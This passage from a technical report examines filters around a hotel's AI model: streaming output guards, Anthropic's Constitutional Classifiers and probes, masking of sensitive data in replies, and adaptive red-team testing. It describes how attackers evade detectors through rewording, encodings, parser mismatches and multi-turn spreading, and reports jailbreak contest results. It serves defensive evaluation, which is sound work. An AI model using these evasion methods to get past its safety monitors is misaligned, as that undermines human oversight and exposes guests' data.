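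*Run One, Get Two* (2026) tests a newer detector, ToRA, on the same 813 replies. ToRA is meant for models that people run on their own machines. With false alarms held at 5%, it caught 83.6% of the unsafe replies with a median delay of 5 tokens, while Qwen3Guard caught 84.7% with a median delay of 7. With false alarms held at 1%, the delays rose to 8.3 tokens for ToRA and 17 for Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard's two-token rule may explain part of the difference, according to the paper. On another benchmark, ToRA did slightly worse than Qwen3Guard.

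These delays suggest how long a hold-back buffer should be. In about half of the cases that Qwen3Guard detects at the 1% setting, a 17-token buffer would stop the unsafe text before any of it reached the guest. This buffer would add about a third of a second. Zhao and colleagues used a 40-token buffer, which would add 0.8 seconds, when they combined the guard with a system that has the model rewrite flagged passages.

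### Stopping before anything has gone wrong

A detector can stop a reply too early. In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first unsafe token in 300 replies and compared this with where Qwen3Guard and the Streaming Content Monitor stepped in. Both tended to stop replies before the unsafe part began. Fang and colleagues think the detectors react to keywords. The monitor's 18% may therefore partly reflect stopping too soon.

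Another explanation is that the guard is judging the prompt rather than the reply. In the data for the Streaming Content Monitor, all but 160 of the 12,837 harmful replies came from harmful prompts. Labelling each reply harmful or safe by its prompt alone would have been right about 79% of the time. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) tests this more directly, with pairs of replies to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. The paper's base guard flagged the unsafe reply and passed the safe one in only 13.9% of pairs. In a later version, 37.4% of the false alarms came within the first three tokens of the reply, when there was almost nothing to judge except the prompt. Further training made the guard rely more on the reply.

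This matters for the hotel because a second check is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. If a guest asks how to kill bedbugs and the prompt filter lets the question through, a reply filter that reacts to the word "kill" will block a good answer.

A team that moves from whole-reply checks to streaming should also reset its thresholds using partial replies. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), classifiers given the first 30% of a reply reached about 85–95% of the score they got on the complete reply. But with a threshold chosen for complete replies, one of them, Llama Guard, flagged almost everything when it had only the prompt.

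Fang and colleagues' detector, NExT-Guard, needs no token labels. It starts from the version of Qwen3Guard for complete texts and uses a sparse autoencoder to break the model's internal state into many features, few of them active at once. The researchers compared how strongly each feature responds to safe and unsafe examples and kept the ones that best distinguish the two, typically 32. While a reply streams, the detector adds up these features' weighted activity at each token and stops the reply if the sum exceeds a threshold.

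Its average F1 score on three sets of replies was 84.3, compared with 77.0 for the next best streaming detector. Nearly all of the lead comes from one set, where it scored 88.8 against 63.7. It trailed by 3.4 points on the second set, and the two were almost level on the third. The Streaming Content Monitor averaged 74.5 on these sets, far below its results on its own data, so streaming detectors seem to transfer to new text as poorly as prompt detectors do. *FreoStream* (2026) also finds that existing streaming guards stop too much sensitive but harmless text and get weaker against jailbreaks.

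### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers for the narrower purpose of stopping people from using jailbreaks to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language about what is and isn't permitted. A language model uses the rules to write examples of both kinds, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them.

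Sharma and colleagues (2025) describe a system with one classifier for prompts and another for replies. The reply classifier is a smaller language model with an added component that scores the text so far at every token. The score estimates whether the complete reply will be harmful. If it exceeds a threshold, the system stops the stream.

Since one alarm ends the reply, the highest score so far matters more than the latest one. Sharma and colleagues built this into the classifier's training. At first, the classifier learns from its score at each token separately, which keeps training stable. Over the first three-quarters of training, they gradually replace each token's score with the highest score up to that token, so a single false peak early in a harmless reply counts as a serious mistake.

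The two classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. They also raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more in a sample of 5,000. An earlier prototype had refused about 44% of traffic, too much for a usable product.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, changed the design in three steps. The old reply classifier didn't see the prompt, so it could miss a reply whose meaning depended on it. They replaced the separate prompt and reply classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt and then judges the reply in the context of the prompt, one batch of tokens at a time. This made the system harder to evade but required 50% more computation, because a larger model now had to process the replies.

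Next they put a smaller classifier in front, about a third of the size, which takes less computing to run. It checks all traffic and passes roughly 10% on to the larger one. The first stage can be oversensitive because the second makes the decision, so a false alarm only adds some computing. Better software and newer models account for a good part of the savings at this step.

The last step replaced the first classifier with a linear probe. While a language model writes, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score for each token. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters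 would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Like other streaming detectors, a probe has difficulty with unfinished text. If two replies share a harmless opening and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the score for the opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues gave more weight in training to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, so the probe could score the opening as harmless without a penalty. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens, for the same purpose as Qwen3Guard's two-token rule.

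In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the decision weights the probe's and classifier's scores nearly equally. The table compares the systems.

| System | Computing cost relative to the old design | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Old design, separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
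| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The paper's headline 40-fold reduction in compute is relative to the compute-heavy exchange classifier. Compared with the old design, the reduction is still about 29-fold. If the old design in this table used about as much compute as the 2025 system, the new one would add less than 1% to the compute needed to run the model. The researchers compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the old design refused only 0.073%, so the improvement is smaller than that comparison suggests. The probe on its own also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did.

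### What an edge filter can copy

These classifiers run beside the model, on the provider's side. The probe has to run there because it needs the model's activations, and a firewall at the edge receives only text. If the hotel gets its model from an outside provider, it normally has no access to the activations either. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes the advantage of probes in general, which reuse a model's internal features, while other filters run a second language model over the text.

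The rest of the design could work at the edge. A proxy that handles both directions has the guest's message and the reply, so it could judge them together as the exchange classifier does, though without the developer's instructions or any documents the server added. It could also check every reply with a small classifier and send only suspicious ones to a larger one. Without the probe, Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage system used about eight times as much computing as the final one. An edge network would have to pay for that computing, which is in addition to the model's own.

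A filter beside the model can also stop it from generating more text. When an edge filter cuts off a reply, the guest sees no more of it, but the model keeps generating and the hotel pays for the remaining tokens unless the hotel's server detects the closed connection and cancels the request.

A filter at the edge is still necessary when the provider runs its own classifiers, because the two cover different things. Anthropic trained its classifiers to recognise help with weapons. They are not designed to stop an assistant from giving a caller the phone number of the guest in room 12. A filter that uses a simple pattern and a hold-back buffer of ten tokens might catch that.

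## Rewriting a risky reply

A filter that finds a phone number in a reply can remove the number and deliver the rest instead of discarding the whole reply.

A filter that rewrites a risky reply replaces the model's reply with a different one, and the conversation continues normally. The new reply arrives with the status code of a successful answer, so a chat window displays it like any other. When the filter blocks a reply instead, it withholds the reply or cuts it off partway, and returns an error or a signal that a filter intervened.

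### Four versions of one answer

Suppose a guest called Ana asks the hotel's assistant whether she can still cancel, and the assistant answers, "Yes, cancelling is free until Friday. We'll refund card 4111 1111 1111 1111 and send the confirmation to ana@example.com." The answer is correct, but the hotel doesn't want card numbers or email addresses in the chat, because it can't be sure who is typing. The table shows four ways to rewrite the reply, ordered by how much of it the filter may change.

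| Form | What Ana receives |
|---|---|
| Masking the sensitive spans | Yes, cancelling is free until Friday. We'll refund card `**** **** **** 1111` and send the confirmation to [CONTACT_EMAIL]. |
| Deleting the passage | Yes, cancelling is free until Friday. |
| Substituting a standard message | Sorry, I can't show that answer. Please ask the front desk. |
| Having a model write a safer version | Yes, you can cancel free of charge until Friday. We'll refund the card you paid with and email you a confirmation. |

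Masking keeps every other word. Deleting the second sentence also removes the news that Ana will get a refund. The standard message omits the correct answer too, so it is hardly better for Ana than a block. The model's version reads best but is the riskiest, because a model that rewrites the whole reply can change any word, including "Friday".

Products sometimes return a standard message when they block a prompt. Cloudflare's *Get started with Firewall for AI* has an example rule that blocks prompts containing personal data and returns "Your request was blocked. Please rephrase your request." The model never receives the prompt, so the message doesn't replace a model's reply.

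The best argument for masking is that it makes false alarms less harmful. Suppose the assistant sends 100,000 harmless replies a day and the filter wrongly finds sensitive data in 0.5% of them. If it blocks those replies or replaces them with a standard message, 500 guests get no answer. If it masks them and four in five are still usable, only 100 guests get no answer. The hotel can therefore accept more false alarms with masking than with the other two methods.

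### Akamai's Modify action

Akamai's 2025 brief says that Modify removes or alters unsafe content "while maintaining a natural conversation flow". It doesn't specify whether this means masking the content, having a model rewrite the reply, or something else.

Akamai's public documentation doesn't show the action in use. *Protect your AI apps* introduces the firewall and describes it as in limited availability. It says the firewall can detect and flag data leaks and toxic language in replies, but it doesn't mention altering the replies. Customers have to log in to read the set-up instructions.

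Zuplo's gateway calls Akamai's detector, so its documentation gives some idea of what the detector returns. In Zuplo's June 2026 policy for replies, each Akamai rule has one of two actions. On "deny", the gateway replaces the reply with a "forbidden" error. On "alert", it logs a warning and lets the reply through, unless the operator chooses to treat alerts as denials. The gateway sends Akamai a copy of the text, and if Akamai doesn't deny it, the user receives the original unchanged. Zuplo's newer policy, which also handles streams, enforces only denials.

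Zuplo has described its Akamai integration inconsistently. In April 2026, Zuplo's *Akamai AI Firewall* repeated the Modify claim almost word for word from Akamai's brief. By June, Zuplo described the same integration as one that blocks. But *AI-Powered Applications on Akamai*, a Zuplo reference architecture still online in November, lists Modify as an action that removes or redacts sensitive content.

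Akamai's *AI Security* also promises redaction, by a gateway called AAM rather than the firewall itself. The gateway gets a verdict from the firewall, then redacts personal data and secrets before passing the text on. AAM appears to be the product described in Akamai's *AI and API Manager*, and that product runs on Zuplo's software. Zuplo has a separate masking tool, so the redaction may well be real.

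The "AI rules" described in Akamai's *Update an AI rule's action*, which can only alert, deny or do nothing, almost certainly belong to a product other than Firewall for AI, so they are misleading as evidence against Modify. They are listed under WAF rules both in the programming interface that page documents and in Akamai's *AI rules*, a guide for customers who manage their settings with the configuration tool Terraform. Akamai's *AI-powered WAF detections* (2026) announced new interfaces for managing detections of that name on 13 August. Walter (2026), in *Build Transformative Security with AI-Powered WAF Detections*, explains that these detections use AI to find ordinary web attacks, such as SQL injection, which smuggles commands into a database query. Akamai's *Responsible use of AI in App & API Protector and related solutions* lists them separately from Firewall for AI.

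According to that last document, the firewall holds requests, replies and streams in a temporary buffer, inspects the readable text, and erases it afterwards. This doesn't show that it alters replies, because a firewall that only blocks them needs such a buffer too. Akamai says it obscures personal data in logs, which it keeps for 30 days, and in research samples, which it keeps for up to 90 days. That protects guests from people who read the logs, but it doesn't change the assistant's replies.

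Modify may be available to customers whose applications run on Akamai's edge. The public documentation doesn't show what it does to a stream or what text the user receives, so a hotel that needs the feature should ask Akamai to demonstrate it on a reply like Ana's.

### Cloudflare and Fastly

In August 2025, Cloudflare called handling model replies "a major part of our roadmap". A year later, its documentation still described scanning incoming requests, which customers could monitor, block or challenge. In October 2026, Cloudflare announced a WAF feature that compares requests with responses to find exposed data, but this detection does not by itself remove the data from a reply.

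SC Media reported in 2024 that Cloudflare's customers could write rules to remove financial information from a model's replies. Cloudflare's later reference architecture mentions only logging for replies, so customers who want to redact replies need the company's AI gateway.

Fastly's launch material gives no sign that its firewall alters replies.

### Masking in a documented product

Zuplo's gateway documentation explains masking in much more detail. The *Data Loss Prevention (DLP) Policy* covers 62 types of data, which the gateway recognises with patterns, checksums and nearby words. The scanner runs inside the gateway and sends nothing to an outside service.

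The operator writes separate rules for prompts and replies. If either has no rules, the gateway doesn't scan it. Each rule can mask a type of data, block the message or log the finding. By default, the gateway replaces masked data with a placeholder that names its type, such as [CONTACT_EMAIL] in Ana's reply. According to Zuplo, this keeps masked conversations understandable to the model, which matters if the application sends earlier masked messages back to it. For card numbers, the operator can keep the last four digits and replace the rest with asterisks.

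One of Zuplo's examples blocks replies that contain personal data, except for card numbers, which it masks. Under those rules, Ana would get no answer, because her email address would trigger the block even though the card number would not. For her to get a reply, the hotel would have to set email addresses to "mask" as well.

It would also have to exempt its own reservations address, or the assistant couldn't tell guests where to write. Zuplo lets operators list exact strings for the scanner to ignore. Matching is case-sensitive, so exempting the lower-case address doesn't work if the model capitalizes the first letter.

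Operators choose how much evidence a rule requires. The standard setting flags a card number on its own because the pattern is distinctive, but flags a three-digit security code only if a word such as "cvv" appears nearby. The strictest setting requires a nearby word for every data type that has associated words, and the loosest flags every pattern match. Zuplo warns that the loosest setting produces many false alarms and recommends combining it with logging.

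### A number split between two pieces

Masking also has trouble with a number split between pieces of a streamed reply. Zuplo's gateway collects streamed text into pieces of at least 64 characters. If the first piece of Ana's reply is exactly 64 characters long, it ends with "4111 111", and the second begins with "1 1111 1111".

A scanner that checks each piece separately finds seven digits and then nine. Neither is a card number, so it releases both pieces, and Ana's screen shows all sixteen digits.

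By default, Zuplo's gateway avoids this by scanning overlapping text:

1. It holds back the first piece until the second arrives.
2. It scans the second piece together with the end of the text it has already scanned, up to 512 characters.
3. It finds all sixteen digits, confirms the checksum, and masks the digits in both pieces.
4. It releases the first piece and holds the second until it has scanned the next piece or the reply ends.

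This delays the reply by about 64 characters, or about a third of a second at 50 tokens a second and four characters a token.

The operator can choose a different balance between delay and coverage.

| Setting | How long the user waits | What can get through |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping pieces (default) | For about one more piece | The start of a value longer than about 128 characters |
| Separate pieces | For the current piece | Any value split between two pieces |
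| Whole reply | Until the model has finished | Nothing because of a split |
| No scanning of streams | No extra wait | Everything |

The default setting has other gaps. The scanner needs the word "CVV" to recognise a three-digit security code, so if a reply gives the code and only identifies it as a CVV two sentences later, the digits may already be on the screen. The gateway can then only block the rest of the reply. The gateway also fails to recognise multi-line private encryption keys if they are split between pieces.

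Scanning the whole reply closes these gaps and lets the gateway return a proper error if it has to block. The wait may be short enough to make this the better setting for a hotel assistant that mostly writes two or three sentences.

Masking also fails when the evidence for a value is spread across two message fields, because changing either field alone wouldn't remove the value. Zuplo's gateway blocks the message in that case.

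### Replies that stop working

A placeholder can break text that another program has to read. Suppose a travel agency's software asks the hotel's assistant for a booking in JSON, and the model writes the card number without quotation marks:

`{"nights": 3, "card": 4111111111111111}`

After masking, the agency's program receives this:

`{"nights": 3, "card": [FINANCE_CREDIT_CARD]}`

This is not valid JSON, so the program rejects the whole booking, including the number of nights. If the model had put the card number in quotation marks, the masked text would still be valid JSON, and the program might store the placeholder in its place. That could be worse, because nobody would notice until the hotel tried to charge the card.

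Zuplo's gateway leaves the technical fields around a reply, such as the model's name and the token count, unchanged. But when a model writes its answer as JSON, the gateway masks that JSON like any other reply text. The same applies to program code, so if the assistant for the hotel's developers writes a script that contains a test card number, masking the number can make the script fail.

Some applications also request the probability the model assigned to each token. Zuplo's gateway removes these probabilities from the streamed replies it scans, because they describe text that may have changed. They normally come with the tokens themselves, so leaving them in could also reveal the digits the gateway had just masked.

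### Replies that change their meaning

Deletion can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Suppose the assistant had told Ana, "Cancelling is free until Friday. Bookings made through deals@example.com are not refundable." A filter that deletes any sentence with an email address would leave only the first sentence. If Ana booked through that address, she would believe she could get a refund. Masking would at least have kept the warning that some bookings are not refundable, and she could have asked which ones.

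A model that rewrites the reply can make subtler mistakes. It might change "until Friday" to "until the end of the week", and Ana might then cancel on Saturday and lose her deposit. A model at the edge can't check the date because it has the reply and perhaps the question, but not the cancellation policy that the hotel's server retrieved. Like a judge model, it is also vulnerable to injection if the reply contains an instruction from a guest review.

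The hotel could reduce this risk by comparing the two versions automatically. If a date, price or quantity in the original is missing or different in the new version, the filter can send the standard message instead. This wouldn't catch a dropped "not", but it would catch the mistake about Friday.

Akamai promises a natural conversation flow, but when a rewritten reply reads smoothly, neither the guest nor the hotel's staff can easily tell that a filter has changed it. A placeholder in square brackets looks clumsy, but it lets Ana see that something is missing and ask for it at the front desk. For facts that guests act on, such as prices and deadlines, a visible placeholder is probably better than a smooth rewrite.

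### Facts that remain after masking

Masking removes a value, but the rest of the reply can still reveal private information. Suppose a caller asks for the phone number of the guest in room 12, and the masked reply reads, "The surgeon in room 12 is here for the transplant congress until Sunday. Her number is [CONTACT_PHONE]." The caller doesn't get the number, but he learns her profession, why she is in town and when she will leave, so he could find her without it. Anyone with the congress programme might also be able to work out her name.

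Patterns and checksums can't prevent this, because the revealing sentence has no fixed format. A language model might recognise it, but it would have to estimate what the caller could infer, which depends on what the caller already knows.

A placeholder that names a type of identity document also reveals that the hotel has that document on file. Zuplo lets the operator use a neutral word such as "[REDACTED]" instead, which hides the type of data but still reveals that the hotel has it.

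A partial mask protects long values better than short ones. A card number with only its last four digits showing has twelve hidden digits. The checksum rules out nine in ten combinations, which leaves 100 billion. If the hotel used the same setting for a six-digit door code, only two digits would be hidden, and a thief would need to try at most 100 codes. Zuplo's gateway masks a value completely only if the value is no longer than the part the operator has chosen to leave visible.

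Masking at the edge also leaves the original reply on the hotel's server. If the server keeps its own record of the conversation, it sends the full card number to the model again with Ana's next question, and the filter has to catch the number each time the model repeats it.

It is safer to keep private data from reaching the model in the first place. In Zuplo's reference architecture, the model gets customer data through tools, and a gateway checks every tool call so that the model can retrieve only what the current user is allowed to see.

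### Actions that have already happened

Rewriting can't undo anything the assistant did before it replied. Suppose an injected instruction makes a hotel's assistant refund €900 to a stranger's card, and the assistant then reports, "I've refunded €900 to card 4111 1111 1111 1111." A filter at the edge can mask the card number, but the refund has already gone through. Masking could even make the fraud harder to investigate if the hotel kept only the masked reply, because staff would need the full number to trace the money.

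To use a tool, a model sends the application a request with the tool's name and the values to use, known as arguments. A gateway between the model and the application can inspect this request before the application carries it out. Zuplo's masking policy scans the arguments by default.

Blocking a tool call usually makes more sense than masking its arguments. If the assistant asks an email tool to send Ana her confirmation and the gateway masks her address, the tool receives "[CONTACT_EMAIL]" as the recipient. At best the tool returns an error, and at worst the assistant wrongly tells Ana that her confirmation is on its way. Zuplo's documented settings either apply the same rules to arguments as to ordinary text or exempt arguments from all of them. An operator who wants to mask email addresses in the chat but keep them intact for the email tool would have to exempt the arguments, which would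 also let card numbers through.

### What a test would have to measure

Studies of rewriting need to measure both how much harm it prevents and how much it reduces usefulness. The closest example so far is Bhagwatkar and colleagues' test of the Sanitizer, which rewrites the tool results an agent reads rather than the replies users receive. In the main AgentDojo test, the Sanitizer stopped every attack but lowered the agent's ordinary success rate by about nine percentage points.

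That result doesn't carry over to Ana's reply, because the sentence with the card number also told her about the refund, whereas a filter can delete a suspicious sentence from a tool result without removing anything the user needs. Akamai's brief and Zuplo's documentation give no figures on how often rewriting misses sensitive data or spoils a good answer. They also report no test of rewritten replies at the edge, so a customer can't use them to judge how well rewriting works there.

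The hotel could test the filter itself by taking 500 typical replies, adding invented card numbers and addresses to half of them, and sending them all through. Staff would then count the invented values that got through, the answers that became wrong or useless, and the clean replies that the filter changed. If none of the 250 replies with planted data leaked anything, the hotel could be about 95% confident that the leak rate for replies of that kind was below 1.2%. It would also need the other two counts, because a filter that replaced every reply with a stock message would leak nothing either.

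## How detection holds up when the attacker adapts

If the hotel sends 500 prepared replies through its filter and nothing leaks, it learns only how the filter handles those 500. A detector's score on a published collection of attacks has the same limit, because those attacks are fixed before the test begins, while an attacker on the hotel's website can write a new message after one is refused.

### Static and adaptive tests

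In a static test, the tester sends a list of attacks fixed in advance and counts how many the detector flags. In an adaptive test, the tester changes the attack in response to what the detector blocked or passed, and continues until an attack works or the budget runs out.

Suppose a detector catches 980 of the 1,000 attacks in a static test. The 98% detection rate counts each attack once, but an attacker who finds one of the 20 missed attacks can send it every day and post it on a forum. The detection rate on the attacks that follow could be close to zero, even though the detector hasn't changed.

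Static tests are still useful. They give every product the same input, so buyers can compare products and vendors can check whether an update made anything worse. They also work well for measuring false alarms, because a guest who asks about breakfast isn't trying to influence the filter.

An adaptive test shows what an attacker with a given level of skill, time and information could do. One success proves that the defence can be bypassed. A failure is weaker evidence, since it shows only that these testers did not succeed with the resources they had. The result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the testers made, what they knew about the defence, and what counted as a success.

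Defences that stop standard attacks can still fail against stronger or adaptive ones. Bhagwatkar and colleagues' Sanitizer let through none of the standard attacks in AgentDojo, but 30% of the stronger ones they tried on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to twelve published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences.

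### A hundred attempts at 2%

If attempts are independent and each has probability *q* of passing the filter, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts passes is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. With a 2% chance per attempt, the chance over 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

| Chance of passing per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
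| 2% | 18% | 87% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

A filter would have to stop about 99.95% of attacks to keep an attacker with 100 independent attempts below a 5% chance of success. Jacob and colleagues' large PromptShield model caught 65.3% of attacks at a false positive rate of 0.1%. At that detection rate, an attacker would have an 88% chance of getting past the model at least once in five independent attempts.

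Real attempts aren't independent, which can help either side. A detector normally gives the same text the same score each time, so resending a blocked message achieves nothing. Attempts by one person also tend to resemble each other. Suppose half of all attackers use ideas that pass 4% of the time and the other half use ideas that never pass. The average is still 2% per attempt, but after 100 attempts only about 49% of the attackers have succeeded.

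Learning from refusals has the opposite effect. Suppose an attacker's first attempt has a 2% chance of passing, and he learns enough from each refusal to raise that chance by a tenth, to 2.2%, then 2.42%, and so on. By the twentieth attempt his chance is about 12%, and the chance that at least one of the twenty has passed is about 70%, compared with 33% if he learned nothing.

An attack works only if it passes the filter and the assistant obeys it, and the assistant's answers to the same prompt vary. If a message always passes the filter and the assistant obeys it 5% of the time, sending it 100 times gives a 99% chance that the assistant obeys at least once, so the attacker has no reason to reword it.

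### How attackers vary a message

An attacker has several ways to change a blocked message while keeping its purpose. The table puts them in four classes.

| Class | Why the detector may miss it | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Different wording or language | The text no longer resembles the attacks in the list or the training data | Training examples with many phrasings and languages |
| Different encoding | The characters change but the assistant can still recover the meaning | Converting text to a standard form before scoring it |
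| A difference in how filter and application read the request | The detector scores other text than the model receives | The same parsing rules at both ends |
| Intent spread over several turns | Each message is harmless by itself | Scoring the conversation as a whole |

Wording is the hardest of these to cover completely. Gakh and Bahsi found that two lists of patterns missed attacks because of a single verb. A trained classifier works better on new phrasings, but it may perform poorly in a language that is rare in its training data, even when the assistant works well in that language.

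Encoded attacks exploit the fact that the model behind the hotel's assistant, which may have a thousand times as many parameters as the detector, can often make sense of text that the detector can't. Converting all text to a standard form helps with encodings that somebody has anticipated. Adding examples also works, and raised Rebuff's detection of look-alike letters from 71.8% to 99.7%. Blocking everything that looks encoded is a cruder option. Claude Sonnet 4.6's false alarms on encoded requests matter less to a hotel, whose guests rarely write in Base64, than to a company that sells programming tools.

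Ordinary WAFs have long had trouble with ambiguous requests, which the filter may interpret one way and the application another. Fastly says its WAF analyses whether a request would actually execute, and according to the market research firm IDC, the company says this lets 90% of its customers run the WAF in full blocking mode. This approach helps against attacks on databases, because a database runs only commands that follow its grammar. An AI assistant, however, can follow an instruction that has three spelling mistakes and is half in Portuguese, so the firewall can't determine by parsing a prompt whether the assistant would act on it.

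An edge filter has trouble detecting intent spread over several turns, because the hotel's server adds the earlier messages only after the latest one has passed the edge. A guest could ask five innocent questions whose answers together reveal something the hotel would never have told him in a single answer. To score the conversation, the firewall would have to store it, which costs money, and the hotel wants to keep guests' messages in as few places as possible. Some applications send the whole conversation with each request, so the filter can score it without storing anything.

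All of these changes work only if the assistant can still interpret the message. A heavily disguised message may get past the filter but produce only a request to rephrase. Attackers therefore look for a message that the detector passes and the model follows, but many changes that help with one make the other less likely. Better models probably make such messages easier to find, unless detectors improve as quickly.

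### Cloudflare's test of its own firewall

Cloudflare's *We tested our own WAF with frontier AI models* (2026) reports an authorised, adaptive test in which the company used AI models to attack its own WAF on a staging site (a version of a website kept for testing). The tester changed each request according to what the WAF had blocked or passed, worked through six categories of attack, and found gaps in detection.

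This test covered the ordinary WAF and produced no detection rate for the injection score. A gap in a rule for database attacks does not show whether a prompt demanding a pirate limerick would get through.

The method also works against prompt filters, because the tester needs only the verdict on each request, and a prompt filter reveals its verdict whenever it blocks a message. Cloudflare explained in June 2026 that one rule could traditionally catch many variants of an attack because they shared a recognisable signature, but that a model that learns from each block keeps rewriting the attack until the signature is gone. Language models are also good at rewriting, and a prompt gives them more freedom than a database command because it doesn't have to follow a fixed syntax.

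It is harder to tell whether a malicious prompt worked than whether a planted command ran on a staging site, because somebody has to decide whether the assistant's reply did what the attacker wanted. The hotel could make this easier by adding an invented guest with an invented phone number to the test database. The attack has worked if a simple search finds that number in a reply.

For a prompt version of the test, the hotel might choose three goals, such as getting the invented number, the developer's instructions and a refund that the rules forbid. It could make 50 separate runs at each goal, allow up to 100 messages in each, and record the message at which each run first succeeds. If 2 runs in 50 succeed within 10 messages and 30 succeed within 100, the hotel can see how the chance of success grows as an attacker keeps trying, which it couldn't see from a single detection rate. After fixing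 a gap, it should run the whole test again, because replaying the old attacks would only be a static test of the fix.

Cloudflare also invites outsiders to attack the WAF. In October 2026, it started a "capture the flag" contest as part of its bug bounty programme, which pays researchers for reporting flaws (Cloudflare, 2026). This contest, too, is about web attacks. Participants try to bypass the WAF in front of an application written in PHP, a programming language for websites, and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Outsiders will try things that the company's own engineers wouldn't think of. But a contest mostly produces a list of bypasses, and nobody can calculate a success rate from that without a record of the failed attempts.

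### Outside tests of named products

For the *Cloud WAAP Cloudflare CyberRisk Report* (2024), SecureIQLab, an outside laboratory with a published method, simulated thousands of attacks on Cloudflare's WAF and API protection. Cloudflare scored 81.82% for security, slightly below the average of the twelve products the laboratory reported on, and 89% for ease of operation, which was above average. The results are more than two years old, and Cloudflare has changed its detection a good deal since then.

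Check Point's *WAF Security Test Results 2026* is larger and more recent. It covers 14 vendors, including Cloudflare and Check Point itself, and uses over a million legitimate requests and 74,000 malicious ones. Check Point rightly says that attackers increasingly rely on evasion and that testing has to evolve accordingly, but its test still uses a fixed list of requests chosen beforehand. It can therefore only show how a WAF handles known tricks, which is still useful because most attackers use them.

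open-appsec, an open-source WAF project that belongs to Check Point, ranks its own product, which warrants some suspicion, but it publishes the test tool so others can check the results. Anyone can run the tool with a single command, or try a quick version with 5% of the data. It summarises each product by its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of attacks it blocks and the share of legitimate requests it passes. A WAF that blocks 98% of attacks but also blocks 10% of legitimate requests would still score 94%.

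The open-appsec page also reports that, shortly after the test began, the security company Imperva's service stopped inspecting requests and answered all of them with a redirect to another address. The testers left Imperva out. A script that counted every redirect as a block could have given the product a perfect detection rate.

Both comparisons measure protection against web attacks, not how well the same companies' AI firewalls handle prompts. *BELLS-O* tested prompts but did not include Cloudflare, Akamai or Fastly. A WAF ranking is therefore a poor basis for judging how well any of those three holds up against an adaptive attacker.

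### Thousands of hours against Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have probably had the most thorough adaptive tests of any filters around a language model. In the first test, which Sharma and colleagues describe, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours over two months trying to get answers to ten questions about dangerous weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on all ten questions, but nobody found one.

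However, the participants were attacking the early prototype, which refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, and a filter that strict can be very hard to get past. Sharma and colleagues tested a later version, which raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, with about 10,000 jailbreak prompts written by a language model. The classifiers cut the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, which is a big improvement, but the test was static.

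A later version faced adaptive attackers in a public demonstration in February 2025. Anthropic (2025) reported that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats over a week. Four people got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Attackers had earlier failed for two months against the prototype, but that had not shown that a usable version was unbreakable.

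At a 4.4% success rate per attempt, an attacker would have a 99% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts, yet only about 1% of the participants completed the demonstration. This is mainly because the 4.4% rate is for single prompts, while completing the demonstration required detailed answers to eight questions. The attempts also weren't independent, and many participants will have tried methods that could never have worked.

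Results in such tests depend heavily on how success is defined. Under one set of grading guidelines in the paper, the grader compares an answer with a list of topics and counts it as a jailbreak only if it covers a minimum number of them. The grader also considers technical depth and whether the answer contains concrete steps. Otherwise, a vague answer with the right keywords might pass for a jailbreak. A stricter minimum makes the defence look better, so two success rates are comparable only if the answers were graded in comparable ways.

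Cunningham and colleagues give stronger evidence for the 2026 version. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on it, and no attack produced answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model gives. In this case, the system tested for robustness is also the one with the low refusal rate, 0.05% of real traffic. In its own summary, Anthropic reports about 198,000 attempts and one high-risk vulnerability. The UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the research group FAR.AI also tested versions of the system.

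Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours of testing is weaker evidence of security than it may seem. If successes came at a constant rate, the testers could be 95% confident only that the rate is below one in about 570 hours. At that limit, a hundred skilled people could expect one success in less than a working day. The true rate may be far lower, but the test isn't long enough to establish that. The rate probably isn't constant either, since attackers build on one another's partial successes.

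Cunningham and colleagues redesigned the older system because of adaptive testing. Attackers had beaten it by scattering a harmful request among harmless-looking parts, or by getting the model to disguise its answer. To counter both attacks, the team built the exchange classifier, which judges the reply together with the prompt.

The hotel can't expect the same results from an edge firewall. Anthropic's classifiers cover a narrow subject, and the company could spend months fixing the weaknesses its testers found. Anthropic also doesn't count an attack method as universal if it extracts only one useful answer out of eight, whereas an attacker at the hotel succeeds by getting a single guest's phone number.

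### Limits, bans and faster rules

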